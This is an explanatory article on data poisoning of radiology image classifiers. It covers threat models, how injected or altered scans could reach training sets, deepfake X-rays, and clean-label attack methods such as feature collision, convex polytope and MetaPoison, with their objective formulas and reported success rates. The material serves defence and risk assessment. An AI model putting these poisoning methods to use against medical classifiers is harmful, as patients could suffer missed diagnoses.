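# Clean-label poisoning and training-data injection against radiology image classifiers

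## How a radiology classifier learns, and what poisoning means

A radiology image classifier is a program that takes a medical scan and returns the probability that it shows some finding, such as pneumonia on a chest X-ray or a cancerous nodule on a CT. Developers give the program a large set of example scans labeled with the answers, and an automatic procedure, rather than a programmer writing rules, adjusts it until its outputs match those answers. Data poisoning means deliberately changing the examples so that the finished program makes errors an attacker wants.

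Half of England's NHS trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals) already have AI tools that read chest X-rays alongside radiologists. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the UK government promised to extend them to every trust by 2029. Some security researchers argue that a few hundred poisoned scans, hidden among a million unaltered ones, could make such a tool miss disease in patients the attacker chooses. People could die if these researchers are right, which depends a good deal on how the programs learn.

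### From pixels to a probability

Most radiology classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The review *Developments in Deep Learning Artificial Neural Network Techniques for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes CNNs as the dominant technique for diagnostic images. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains to radiologists how CNNs work.

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer of the network slides smaller grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. These are typically 3 × 3. At each position, the computer multiplies the nine filter numbers by the nine pixels beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over an evenly bright patch of lung, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over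 the edge of a rib, where brightness jumps from 50 on the left to 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 50) = 450, so this filter picks out vertical edges. Its sums across the whole image form a new grid called a feature map. Each layer has many filters and produces many feature maps.

The network then sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. The next layer runs its own filters over the results. Early layers tend to respond to general features like edges, and later layers to patterns more specific to the task.

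By the end the network has reduced the scan to a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. One can treat that list as coordinates, so that every scan becomes a point in what researchers call feature space. Two scans can sit close together there without looking much alike to a radiologist, a fact that clean-label poisoning exploits. The final layer multiplies each number *z* in the list by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score to a probability:

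*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. The points that score 0 form a flat boundary through feature space, with "pneumonia" on one side and "no pneumonia" on the other. A poisoner wants to shift that boundary slightly or make certain scans land on the wrong side of it.

### How training sets the numbers

Training is the search for good filters and weights. For each example, the computer compares the network's probability with the label and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. If the network gives a yes-or-no finding probability *p*, the usual loss is −ln *p* when the label is "yes" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "no". For a scan labeled "pneumonia", the loss is 0.11 if the network gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%.

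The computer then works out how the loss *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a weight in the final layer, the derivative is (*p* − *y*) · *z*, where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For the same *z*, the badly wrong 10% answer above therefore gives a derivative nine times as large as the 90% answer does. In practice, the computer averages these derivatives over small batches of images. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes several.

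That formula does not depend on who supplied an image or why, so a doctored scan changes the weights by the same rule as an unaltered one. A single doctored scan will rarely matter much among thousands of others, but a group that all shift the weights in the same direction can matter, especially in a region of feature space with few unaltered scans to offset their effect.

Developers can train a network from scratch, starting from random numbers, but this needs a lot of images, and medical datasets are often small. Yamashita and colleagues describe a tuberculosis study with 1,007 chest X-rays and a mammography study with about 45,000 images. Fine-tuning is more common in radiology. Developers take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million everyday photographs, replace its final layers, and train it further on scans. Some owners also retrain periodically, adding scans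 collected since the last version.

These choices affect an attacker's opportunities to poison a model. Three hundred poisoned images would make up about 30% of a dataset the size of the tuberculosis one, 0.7% of one the size of the mammography set and 0.03% of a set of a million. With fine-tuning, someone could also have tampered with the borrowed network before the hospital trained it on its own data. An attacker gets another chance each time a model is retrained, but none after release if the vendor freezes it then.

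### X-rays, CT and MRI as inputs

A chest X-ray is one flat image. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional slices, commonly several hundred for a thin-slice chest scan. An MRI examination usually contains several stacks, called sequences, each taken with different scanner settings that change how light or dark fluid, fat and other tissue look.

Standard CNNs take flat images, so developers have to decide how to feed in 3D scans or multiple images of the same area. One group that Yamashita and colleagues discuss extracted up to nine flat patches at different angles through each suspicious spot in the lung. Another used three-dimensional filters. A third, working on liver masses, stacked CT images from before and after the injection of contrast dye as if they were the red, green and blue layers of a photograph.

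"300 poisoned images" is therefore ambiguous. For X-rays, it means roughly 300 separate images from perhaps 150 to 300 examinations. If a network trains on single CT slices, all 300 images could come from one patient. If it trains on whole scans, the attacker has to poison 300 scans, which is much more work.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known source of labels is a radiologist who marks what each scan shows. This is expensive because few other people can do it, so developers also use software to search radiologists' existing reports for mentions of a disease. Yamashita and colleagues cite one such system that sorted chest CT reports by whether they described a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. They also cite a project that collected 33,688 lesions that radiologists had marked with arrows, circles and boxes during routine work. Some diseases can be labeled using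 stronger evidence than a reading of the image. A biopsy can settle whether a nodule is cancer, and a nodule that has not grown after years of follow-up is probably benign.

All of these sometimes produce wrong labels, even without an attacker. Mined labels also pose a security risk because perhaps nobody ever looks at the image and its label together. A check by radiologists would catch many scans with plainly false labels, but it would do much less against a poisoned scan whose label is correct.

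### What poisoning is, and what it is not

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Inserting examples is called training-data injection. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker changes. Label flipping changes only the labels, clean-label poisoning changes only the pixels, and other attacks change both. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image still carries the label a competent reader would give it.

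Attackers can also have different goals. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, such as a small bright mark in the corner of an X-ray. Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen image or patient group and needs no trigger when the model is used. Cruder attacks make the model less accurate overall.

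Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker alters a scan when a sound model is about to read it. The changes to the pixels are usually too slight for a person to notice, but they make the model get that scan wrong. The attacker has to alter every scan, though one pattern may work on many, and the attack stops when the attacker loses access. Poisoning happens once, during training, and its effect stays in the weights until someone replaces or repairs the model.

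People easily confuse poisoning with evasion, partly because evasion has had more attention. In *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 43.8% of the surveyed studies were about evasion, so a demonstration that someone "fooled a medical AI" is often not evidence about poisoning. Backdoor attacks combine elements of both. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, they require control of the training data and the test data, because the trigger must also appear in the patient's scan.

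### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a backdoored pneumonia classifier on 1,000 ordinary chest X-rays and on 100 others that show pneumonia and carry the trigger. The attacker wants the classifier to label those 100 "no pneumonia".

| Test X-rays | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "no pneumonia" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, no trigger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
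| No pneumonia, no trigger | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Pneumonia, with trigger | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A false negative is a scan that shows the disease but that the model labels healthy, and there are 10 in the top row. Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that the model catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy scans that it labels healthy, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of all ordinary scans that it labels correctly, here 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%. The attack success rate, calculated from the bottom row alone, is 80%.

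A hospital that ran only the tests in the first two rows would think it had bought a decent classifier. This model misses 10 in 100 pneumonias even without the trigger, so the trigger probably accounts for about 70 of the 80 errors behind the 80% attack success rate. That rate describes only scans that carry the trigger and doesn't measure how many real patients' scans would carry it.

Average performance figures can conceal targeted poisoning of a patient group in much the same way. Suppose the group makes up 2% of pneumonia cases, or two patients in a test set with 100 such cases. If sensitivity within the group falls from 90% to 20%, overall sensitivity falls only to 88.6%.

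### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by goal. Availability attacks make a system useless to everyone, integrity attacks make it produce the answers the attacker wants, and privacy attacks extract data. Nearly all the frightening radiology scenarios are integrity attacks. An availability attack would visibly lower the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

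Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the training data and the full design of the model. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the type of network but not its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has almost nothing, except perhaps the ability to submit scans and see the results. White-box experiments are useful for finding the worst case, but their success doesn't show that a hospital employee could do the same.

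Researchers disagree about who has the access needed to poison a hospital's training data. Chang and colleagues assume that clinicians can query a model and alter the scans it reads, but not its training data. They assign poisoning mainly to outside criminals who break in, for example through weaknesses in the PACS, the system from which a hospital retrieves its stored scans. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues think the attacker is more likely to be an insider, such as a radiology technician or a research coordinator, whose normal job includes contributing data. Their insider knows roughly what kind of model is in use and can add samples, but cannot touch the code or the training machines. Which account fits a given hospital depends on whether its scans are used in anyone's training set, and many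 hospitals simply buy a finished product.

### The claim and the record so far

Abtahi and colleagues argue most directly that a few hundred images can be enough to poison a classifier. In their radiology scenario, someone with PACS access adds 250 to 300 crafted images to a million-image training set during routine retraining, and a pneumonia detector begins to miss the disease in particular demographic groups. They call this a backdoor, but it is closer to targeted poisoning because nobody adds a trigger to the patients' scans.

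The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers neither observed nor tested it. They describe their scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents" and rate their confidence in this one as medium, meaning that the support comes from analogous studies in related fields. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), an interviewer asked Farhad Abtahi whether this is currently happening in health care, and he said no. Deaths would go beyond the harms the paper describes for radiology, which are delayed diagnoses and poorer outcomes.

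There appears to be no publicly confirmed case since then of a radiology model being poisoned in clinical use. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically, but that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000. Chen was talking about cyberattacks of all kinds. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance about poisoning, because a poisoned model's mistakes would look much like the mistakes these models make anyway.

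AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes an attack at an NHS trust that it says was confirmed in May 2026 and affected an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays. The report names no trust, vendor or author, and the attack should not be treated as an established event without better sourcing. Even if the report is accurate, it is not a counterexample, because the attacker reportedly altered scans on their way from the PACS to the AI system and left the training data alone, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

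## Training-data injection: how false or altered scans could enter a dataset

In training-data injection, the attacker adds new labeled images to the training data. Someone who inserts a fake scan into a hospital's archive falsifies a patient's record, but the scan can poison a model only if it reaches a training set with a label attached.

Many published attacks alter existing examples instead. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies backdoor attacks in which the attacker changes some of the images, and often their labels, and puts them back. If an attacker alters *m* of *n* examples, the poison fraction is *m*/*n*. If the attacker adds *m* examples, it is *m*/(*n* + *m*), and every original example remains to offset them. Three hundred altered images would be 30% of the 1,007-image tuberculosis dataset, but 300 added ones would be 23%. The difference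 would be negligible in a dataset of a million images.

Label flipping requires access to the labels, which are often stored in a different system from the scans. Whether an injected image has a false or correct label depends largely on who assigns it. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) gives an example from computer security, in which attackers can submit files to a service that collects suspected malware, but antivirus software assigns the labels. Radiology has the same separation wherever one person supplies scans and another reads them. An attacker who can only supply scans will mostly have to rely on clean-label poisoning.

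An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of its training data. NIST treats control of a model's parameters, or of the source code that trains it, as separate from control of its training data. Both kinds of attack might produce the same backdoor, but if the attacker hadn't altered the data, an investigator who checked every training image would find nothing wrong.

### From the scanner to the training set

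In the executive summary of NIST's security guide, *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, Cawthra, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2020) note that a hospital may have several image archives, because departments can run their own, and that outside specialists may use them too. The guide's second volume describes how a scan moves through the hospital. Staff register the patient, a clinician orders the scan, and someone schedules it. A technologist checks the new image, may add initial notes, and sends it to the PACS. A radiologist then opens it at a workstation and writes down the findings.

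Up to this point, every scan should belong to a registered patient and match an order. The checks for this are meant to prevent mix-ups, but they would also make a scan with no registered patient stand out if anyone looked. An altered scan is harder to judge because staff often change the archive for ordinary reasons. They reject poor images, correct entries that point to the wrong examination, and delete scans past their retention date.

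For research or product development, someone then searches the archive for suitable scans, removes the patients' names, and pairs each scan with a label. This work involves people who may never treat a patient, such as data analysts and research coordinators. A scan added after the export has no order or radiologist's reading, but nobody will notice unless they compare the exported copy with the hospital's records.

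Scans from one hospital can end up in research elsewhere through public datasets such as PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. It holds 168,861 imaging studies from 67,625 patients at a hospital in Alicante, Spain, with labels that its curators drew from the radiologists' reports. *RoentMod*, a paper about editing X-rays with AI, uses only the frontal views of adults, which leaves 88,109 scans. A filter like that checks the angle and the patient's age, but not whether the scan is real.

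The table below shows the whole route. The first two rows follow NIST's guide, and the other three describe common practice, which varies a lot between projects.

| Stage | Who can add or change data | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Technologists, equipment vendors | Match with a patient and an order; a look at image quality |
| PACS | Technologists, radiologists, IT administrators, vendors with remote access | Logins and activity logs; the radiologist's reading |
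| Research export | Data analysts, research coordinators | Selection rules, such as age and type of scan |
| Labeling | Radiologists, other annotators, whoever runs the report-mining software | A second reader, in some projects |
| Training set | The developer's engineers, outside data suppliers | Accuracy on ordinary test scans |

The checks get weaker down the table, at least against a deliberate attacker. Even the early ones depend on how well a hospital runs them. NIST's engineers built a model imaging network in a laboratory, gave every user and device an identity, and logged every transaction. In their guide, they list weaknesses they expect in real hospitals and rate poor logging and excessive access rights as common.

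The same guide rates the likelihood of insider abuse as "high" where a hospital has no protections, but this is weak evidence that insiders are likely to poison data. The guide files insider abuse under confidentiality, which suggests that the term mostly refers to people looking at or taking records they shouldn't. It rates unauthorized changes to stored data, which are closer to poisoning, as "moderate", and it doesn't list adding false scans as a separate threat.

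### An insider and a pneumonia model

In scenario A1, Abtahi and colleagues imagine a poisoned pneumonia classifier. The attack depends on an insider with PACS access. The classifier's errors fall on one patient group, which would make them harder to trace because doctors already know that some groups get worse care and might attribute the missed cases to that instead of investigating.

The "medium" confidence rating for this projection is based on two studies from the wider security literature and an analysis of how hospitals work. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would take 6 to 12 months, but in a variant of their paper's opening story in which lung cancers are missed, discovery takes years. They acknowledge that these time frames come from expert judgment.

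The attack succeeds only under several conditions. Someone has to retrain a model on scans from the archive, and the added scans have to be among those selected. Those scans also need labels that serve the attack. Without a trigger, the network must also be able to distinguish the targeted group from the pixels alone. That's plausible for age or sex, which affect how a chest looks on an X-ray, but much less so for a group that differs only in income or insurance.

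The researchers also describe a dataset pooled from 50 institutions, each contributing 20,000 scans, with 250 poisoned scans from one of them. They say the poisoned scans would be "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection" because they make up only 0.025% of the pooled data. That claim seems too strong, because the poisoned scans make up about 1.2% of that one institution's scans, and an auditor who examined each contributor separately would have a better chance of finding them.

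### Data from outside the hospital

Many developers get their scans from sources other than a hospital they work with. According to NIST, someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The concern is greatest for huge datasets gathered from the web. Outsiders can't easily add scans to a single-hospital dataset like PadChest, but datasets assembled from many sources are more exposed.

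The first COVID-19 X-ray datasets show how little checking there can be. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists problems in earlier work that used them, including sets that mixed children's scans with adults' and images taken from low-resolution PDF files. These problems were accidental, but if images from PDFs could get into a medical model's training data, a malicious contributor could probably have added false or altered scans too.

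A hospital can also buy a network that a vendor has already trained. In another scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, someone adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples at such a vendor and affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. Each hospital might fine-tune the network on its own clean scans and still inherit the backdoor. This is plausible, since NIST describes backdoors that researchers designed to survive clean fine-tuning of a network's last few layers. However, the scenario's "medium" rating seems too high. It rests on one line of research into persistent backdoors and on the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders compromised a software company's updates. That attack shows that intruders can get inside a trusted supplier, but it did not involve training data.

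Some hospitals use federated learning to train a model together without sharing their scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' scans and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who combines them. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one of 20 to 50 institutions is compromised and a model that reads pathology slides begins to misclassify rare cancers at all of them. The attacker could inject images into the local training data or tamper directly with the weight changes. Only injecting images is data poisoning, but the coordinator might not be able to tell which happened, because privacy protections keep other institutions from looking at the images.

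### Fake X-rays and the people who might catch them

Image generators can produce an X-ray from a written description, so an attacker no longer needs a real patient to obtain a new scan. In 2026, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* that tested whether radiologists would notice such fakes. Seventeen radiologists from 12 centers in six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them fake, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement by the journal's publisher, RSNA.

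The study used two sets of images. The first had 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 made with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The second had 55 real chest X-rays and 55 made with RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator built by Stanford researchers. The radiologists rated the quality of the first set and gave diagnoses without knowing what the study was about. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, reports that seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said the set contained AI-generated images. This doesn't mean they identified 41% of the fakes.

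Once the radiologists knew the sets contained fakes, they told real images from fake ones with an average accuracy of 75% on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the RoentGen set, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. The fakes tended to look too neat, with smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. The researchers cautioned that images from later versions of the generators may not show the same signs (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

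This study didn't train a classifier, so it didn't test whether fake X-rays would poison one. Tordjman's warning about hackers injecting images into a hospital network was about wrong diagnoses and medical records that nobody could trust. The fakes were also wholly artificial, whereas a poisoner might prefer to make small changes to a real scan. The results don't show how well radiologists would detect those changes.

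The study suggests that human review would be a poor filter for a large dataset. In a set of a million scans with 300 fakes, a reviewer who catches 75% of fakes and wrongly flags 25% of real scans would flag 225 fakes and about 250,000 real scans. The reviewer would do better with more context, such as the patient's earlier X-rays, but a research dataset may not include them.

In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, describes how a blackmailer could make money from this uncertainty. The blackmailer would tell a hospital that a small percentage of its data is now corrupt and offer to sell it a list of which scans to trust. A hospital with no reliable way to check might pay even if the blackmailer had injected nothing. If the data had already been used to train a model, Cuocolo says, the hospital would have to retrain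 and revalidate that model, which would cost far more than patching ordinary software.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and well-meant fakes

Researchers call honest labeling mistakes label noise. For example, report-mining software might misread "no sign of pneumonia" and label the scan as pneumonia. The network learns from the wrong label just as it would from label flipping, but this isn't poisoning because the error is unintentional.

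Label noise can easily affect more images than an attack would. A 2% error rate in a million-image dataset, for example, would mean 20,000 wrong labels. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, unlike an attacker's changes, but labeling software can also make consistent mistakes. If it consistently misread a phrase that only one hospital's radiologists use, the result could look very much like an attack on that hospital's patients.

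A training set can mislead a network even when the labels are right. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied CNNs with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% from the other two. The networks could identify an X-ray's hospital, partly from the small metal markers that technologists place in the frame. Because the hospital was a strong predictor of the label, a network could score well without learning much about lungs.

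This is shortcut learning, a persistent problem in which the network relies on something that happens to accompany the disease in the training data. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. A dataset from a single region was no safer, although the researchers had expected it to be. The networks in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap* still picked up on where the scans came from, even after the researchers removed the age differences and the PDF images and cropped the scans to the lungs. One explanation they suggest is that a hospital might keep one X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, so the network learns to recognize the machine.

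A hospital marker that a CNN has learned this way works much like a trigger. Someone who knew about it could perhaps change the model's output by adding the marker to a patient's X-ray. That would be evasion rather than poisoning, since the attacker would be exploiting an existing weakness.

Synthetic images are a harder case because developers often add them on purpose, even though they are fake in the same sense as a poisoner's would be. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* lists uses such as enlarging small datasets and adding examples of rare diseases. *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* describes artificial X-rays of a shinbone fracture associated with child abuse. Radiologists could diagnose them accurately, but the three who tried to tell them from real X-rays were right only 45% to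 58% of the time. In RoentMod, researchers edit X-rays to find the shortcuts a model has learned and train it out of them, which makes the model safer.

Synthetic scans can harm a classifier even when a developer adds them in good faith. Suppose a developer has few scans of a rare fracture, generates several hundred more, and takes all the healthy examples from real patients. If the generator makes bones slightly too smooth, the network may learn that smooth bones mean a fracture. It would then do well on a test set with the same mixture but miss fractures in real patients. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap* describes a similar danger when developers process the images of one class differently from those of another.

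### Does intent or effect make data poisoned?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from natural features unless one assumes something about the data or the attack, so the data alone is not enough to tell whether an attack occurred. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they put a hat on something else. A model would presumably learn the same rule from a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats. The researchers also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in a model trained on unaltered ImageNet.

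Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature φ as

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

where *g*(*k*) is the model's average performance on examples that have the feature, after training on exactly *k* others that have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a big difference. This is purely a measure of effect. On X-rays like those that Zech and colleagues used, it might well single out a hospital's metal marker, which would be useful to know but would not be evidence of a crime.

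Finding a backdoor in a finished model doesn't prove poisoning either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of injected backdoor in models trained on clean data. Those were everyday image and language models, but there's no obvious reason radiology models would be exempt.

It makes sense to keep intent in the definition of poisoning and judge harm separately. The definition then covers 300 crafted scans that turn out to have no effect, but excludes an unintended shortcut that leads to missed pneumonias.

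An investigator's work depends partly on whether an error was introduced deliberately. Suppose a hospital discovers that its classifier misses pneumonia unusually often in women over 70. Whatever the cause, the hospital should stop relying on the model for those patients and have radiologists reread the affected scans. But if someone caused the error on purpose, correcting the model for older women isn't enough. The same person may still have access, and may have added scans to other datasets or built in errors that nobody has found yet.

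Most of the evidence about intent will be outside the images. The investigator would want to know who added the scans and when, and whether each one matches a real patient and a real order. Even a complete log may not reveal intent, since a careless research coordinator who uploads a mislabeled batch could leave the same entry as a malicious one. Shortcuts and labeling errors are common, and there are no well-documented cases of poisoning in clinical radiology, so an innocent explanation is the better first guess. The investigator would still be wise to secure the access logs on the first day, before the hospital's systems overwrite them.

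## Clean-label poisoning: how correctly labelled images mislead a model

Suppose an attacker adds an X-ray of a healthy chest to a training set, and a radiologist correctly labels it "no pneumonia". After training, the model also labels an X-ray from a patient with pneumonia "no pneumonia". Every label in the training set is correct, so it is not obvious what the model has learned that is false.

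A model learns a rule from labelled scans and applies it to new ones, but many different rules can fit the same labelled scans. A clean-label attacker adds correctly labelled examples that a bad rule fits as well as a good one, or better. In targeted poisoning, the bad rule is roughly that every scan in one small region of feature space is healthy, and the targeted patient's scan lies in that region. In a backdoor attack, the bad rule is that a certain mark means healthy.

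The attack would be much easier if the attacker controlled the labels, because they could add the chosen pneumonia scan itself, labeled "no pneumonia", and let the network memorize it. Researchers developed clean-label attacks, which don't require that control, mostly by experimenting on photographs of animals and vehicles, so the success rates below are not direct evidence about X-rays.

### Feature collision

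Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision. It involves a target *t*, which is the image the attacker wants the model to misread, and a base *b*, an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the model to name instead. The attacker alters the base to make a poison *p*:

*p* = argmin over *x* of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

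Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, which is the image's position in feature space. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in that space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixel values, which keeps the poison looking like the base so that an honest reader gives it the base's label. The number β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A large β makes the change to the base fainter but leaves the poison further from the target in feature space.

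In the pneumonia example, the poison image looks like a healthy chest to a radiologist, but the model computes nearly the same features for it as for the target, a scan with pneumonia. A model trained on unaltered data would classify the poison image as pneumonia. When the poison image is added to the training set with its correct label, training moves the decision boundary until the image falls on the healthy side. Because the target's features are so similar, it ends up on the healthy side too, although it was never in the training set.

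It may seem odd that a change too faint to notice can move an image so far in feature space. A toy case shows how. Take an image of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a network with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, where every weight in *w* is 0.1. The target's feature is 10 higher than the base's, and β is 1. All the weights are equal, so the best change moves every pixel by the same amount *d*. The feature then moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × *d* = 1,000*d*, and the quantity to minimize is

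(10 − 1,000*d*)² + 10,000*d*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *d* = 10/1,010, or about 0.0099. Each pixel changes by about 1% of the range from black to white, which is two or three steps on a scale of 256 grays. The feature changes by 9.9, which closes nearly the whole gap.

The effect depends on the number of pixels. With only 100, the same calculation gives *d* = 0.5, so every pixel would have to move halfway from black to white, and the feature would still cover only half the gap. Medical images have far more than 10,000 pixels, which helps the attacker. But the poison must match hundreds or thousands of features at once in a real network, and standardizing the brightness of every scan would remove a uniform brightening like the one in the toy case. Real poisons instead use a pattern fitted to the particular network.

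### One image, or about fifty

Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision on a network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze every layer but the last and trained that one to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poisoned image, and it always worked. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

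The researchers say the attack worked so well because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. A hospital that trained only the final layer of a borrowed network on 1,007 chest X-rays, the size of the tuberculosis dataset mentioned earlier, would be in much the same position. If it used 45,000 mammograms instead, it would have far more images than weights, and a single poisoned image would probably be less likely to work. The attacker also has to know the borrowed network's weights, which is realistic if the developer downloaded a public network.

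The attack is much harder when all the layers train. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and airplanes. They altered a single frog image so that its features closely matched those of an airplane, but the attack failed. Training adjusted the network's early filters until the poisoned image's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were.

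To get around this, the researchers laid a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each base image and used about 50 poisons made from different base images. The network could not easily separate all of them from the target, so the target moved with them into the wrong class. The final boundary hardly moved, unlike in the dog and fish experiment, where it turned by 23 degrees on average. The attack made the model call a chosen bird a dog about 60% of the time. In the airplane and frog version, it worked on 53% of randomly chosen targets, and on 70% when the attacker picked airplanes the model was already least sure about.

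Poisoning only 50 images out of 50,000 is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. The network had already learned CIFAR-10 before it trained for ten more epochs with the poisons added. The 30% overlay also stretches the meaning of "clean". It may go unnoticed on a photograph 32 pixels wide, but a radiologist would probably notice a faint second rib cage on a full-size chest X-ray.

A group that included one of the original researchers later reran several attacks under the same set of conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in a setup close to the original. The success rate fell to 51% with a more usual training procedure that included random flips and crops of the images. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were visibly damaged, including an image of a cat that was no longer recognizable.

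### Attacking an unknown network

Feature collision needs the victim's own network, because two images that coincide in one network's feature space may be far apart in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, loosened the requirement. Their convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. The aim is to make the target's features a weighted average of the poisons' features:

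*f*(*t*) = *c*₁*f*(*p*₁) + … + *c*ₖ*f*(*p*ₖ), with every *c* at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

The final layer's score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so averaging images' features also averages their scores. If two poisons score −1 and −3, both on the "no pneumonia" side of zero, a target midway between them must score −2. Zhu and colleagues prove that every flat boundary with all the poisons on one side also puts the target on that side if and only if the target is inside the shape that the poisons form.

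A region is easier to hit than a point, so the attack is more likely to work on a network the attacker has never seen. The attacker makes the poisoned images using substitute networks trained on similar data. In the main test, the victim trained a final layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of them poisoned. The attack succeeded about half the time or more on most networks, while feature collision succeeded less than half the time on all of them. The attack still worked on some networks when the substitutes shared no training images with the victim.

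The gain was fragile, though. When all the layers were trained, poisons designed for the last layer alone almost never worked, so the researchers had to surround the target with poisons in the feature spaces of several layers at once. The attack also changed pixels by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that its success rate fell from 88% to 19% under the more usual training procedure.

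### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

Both of these attacks depend on a feature space that exists before the poisoned training begins. A developer who starts from random numbers has no such space yet. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, dealt with this by going back to what the attacker actually wants:

choose *X*ₚ to minimize *L*_adv(θ\*(*X*ₚ)), where θ\*(*X*ₚ) = argmin over θ of *L*_train(θ; clean images and *X*ₚ)

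*X*ₚ stands for the poisoned images and θ for the network's weights. *L*_train is the ordinary training loss, and *L*_adv measures how far the trained network is from giving the attacker's chosen answer on the target. One minimization is nested inside the other, so solving the problem exactly would require working out how each pixel affects an entire training run, which is impractical for a large network.

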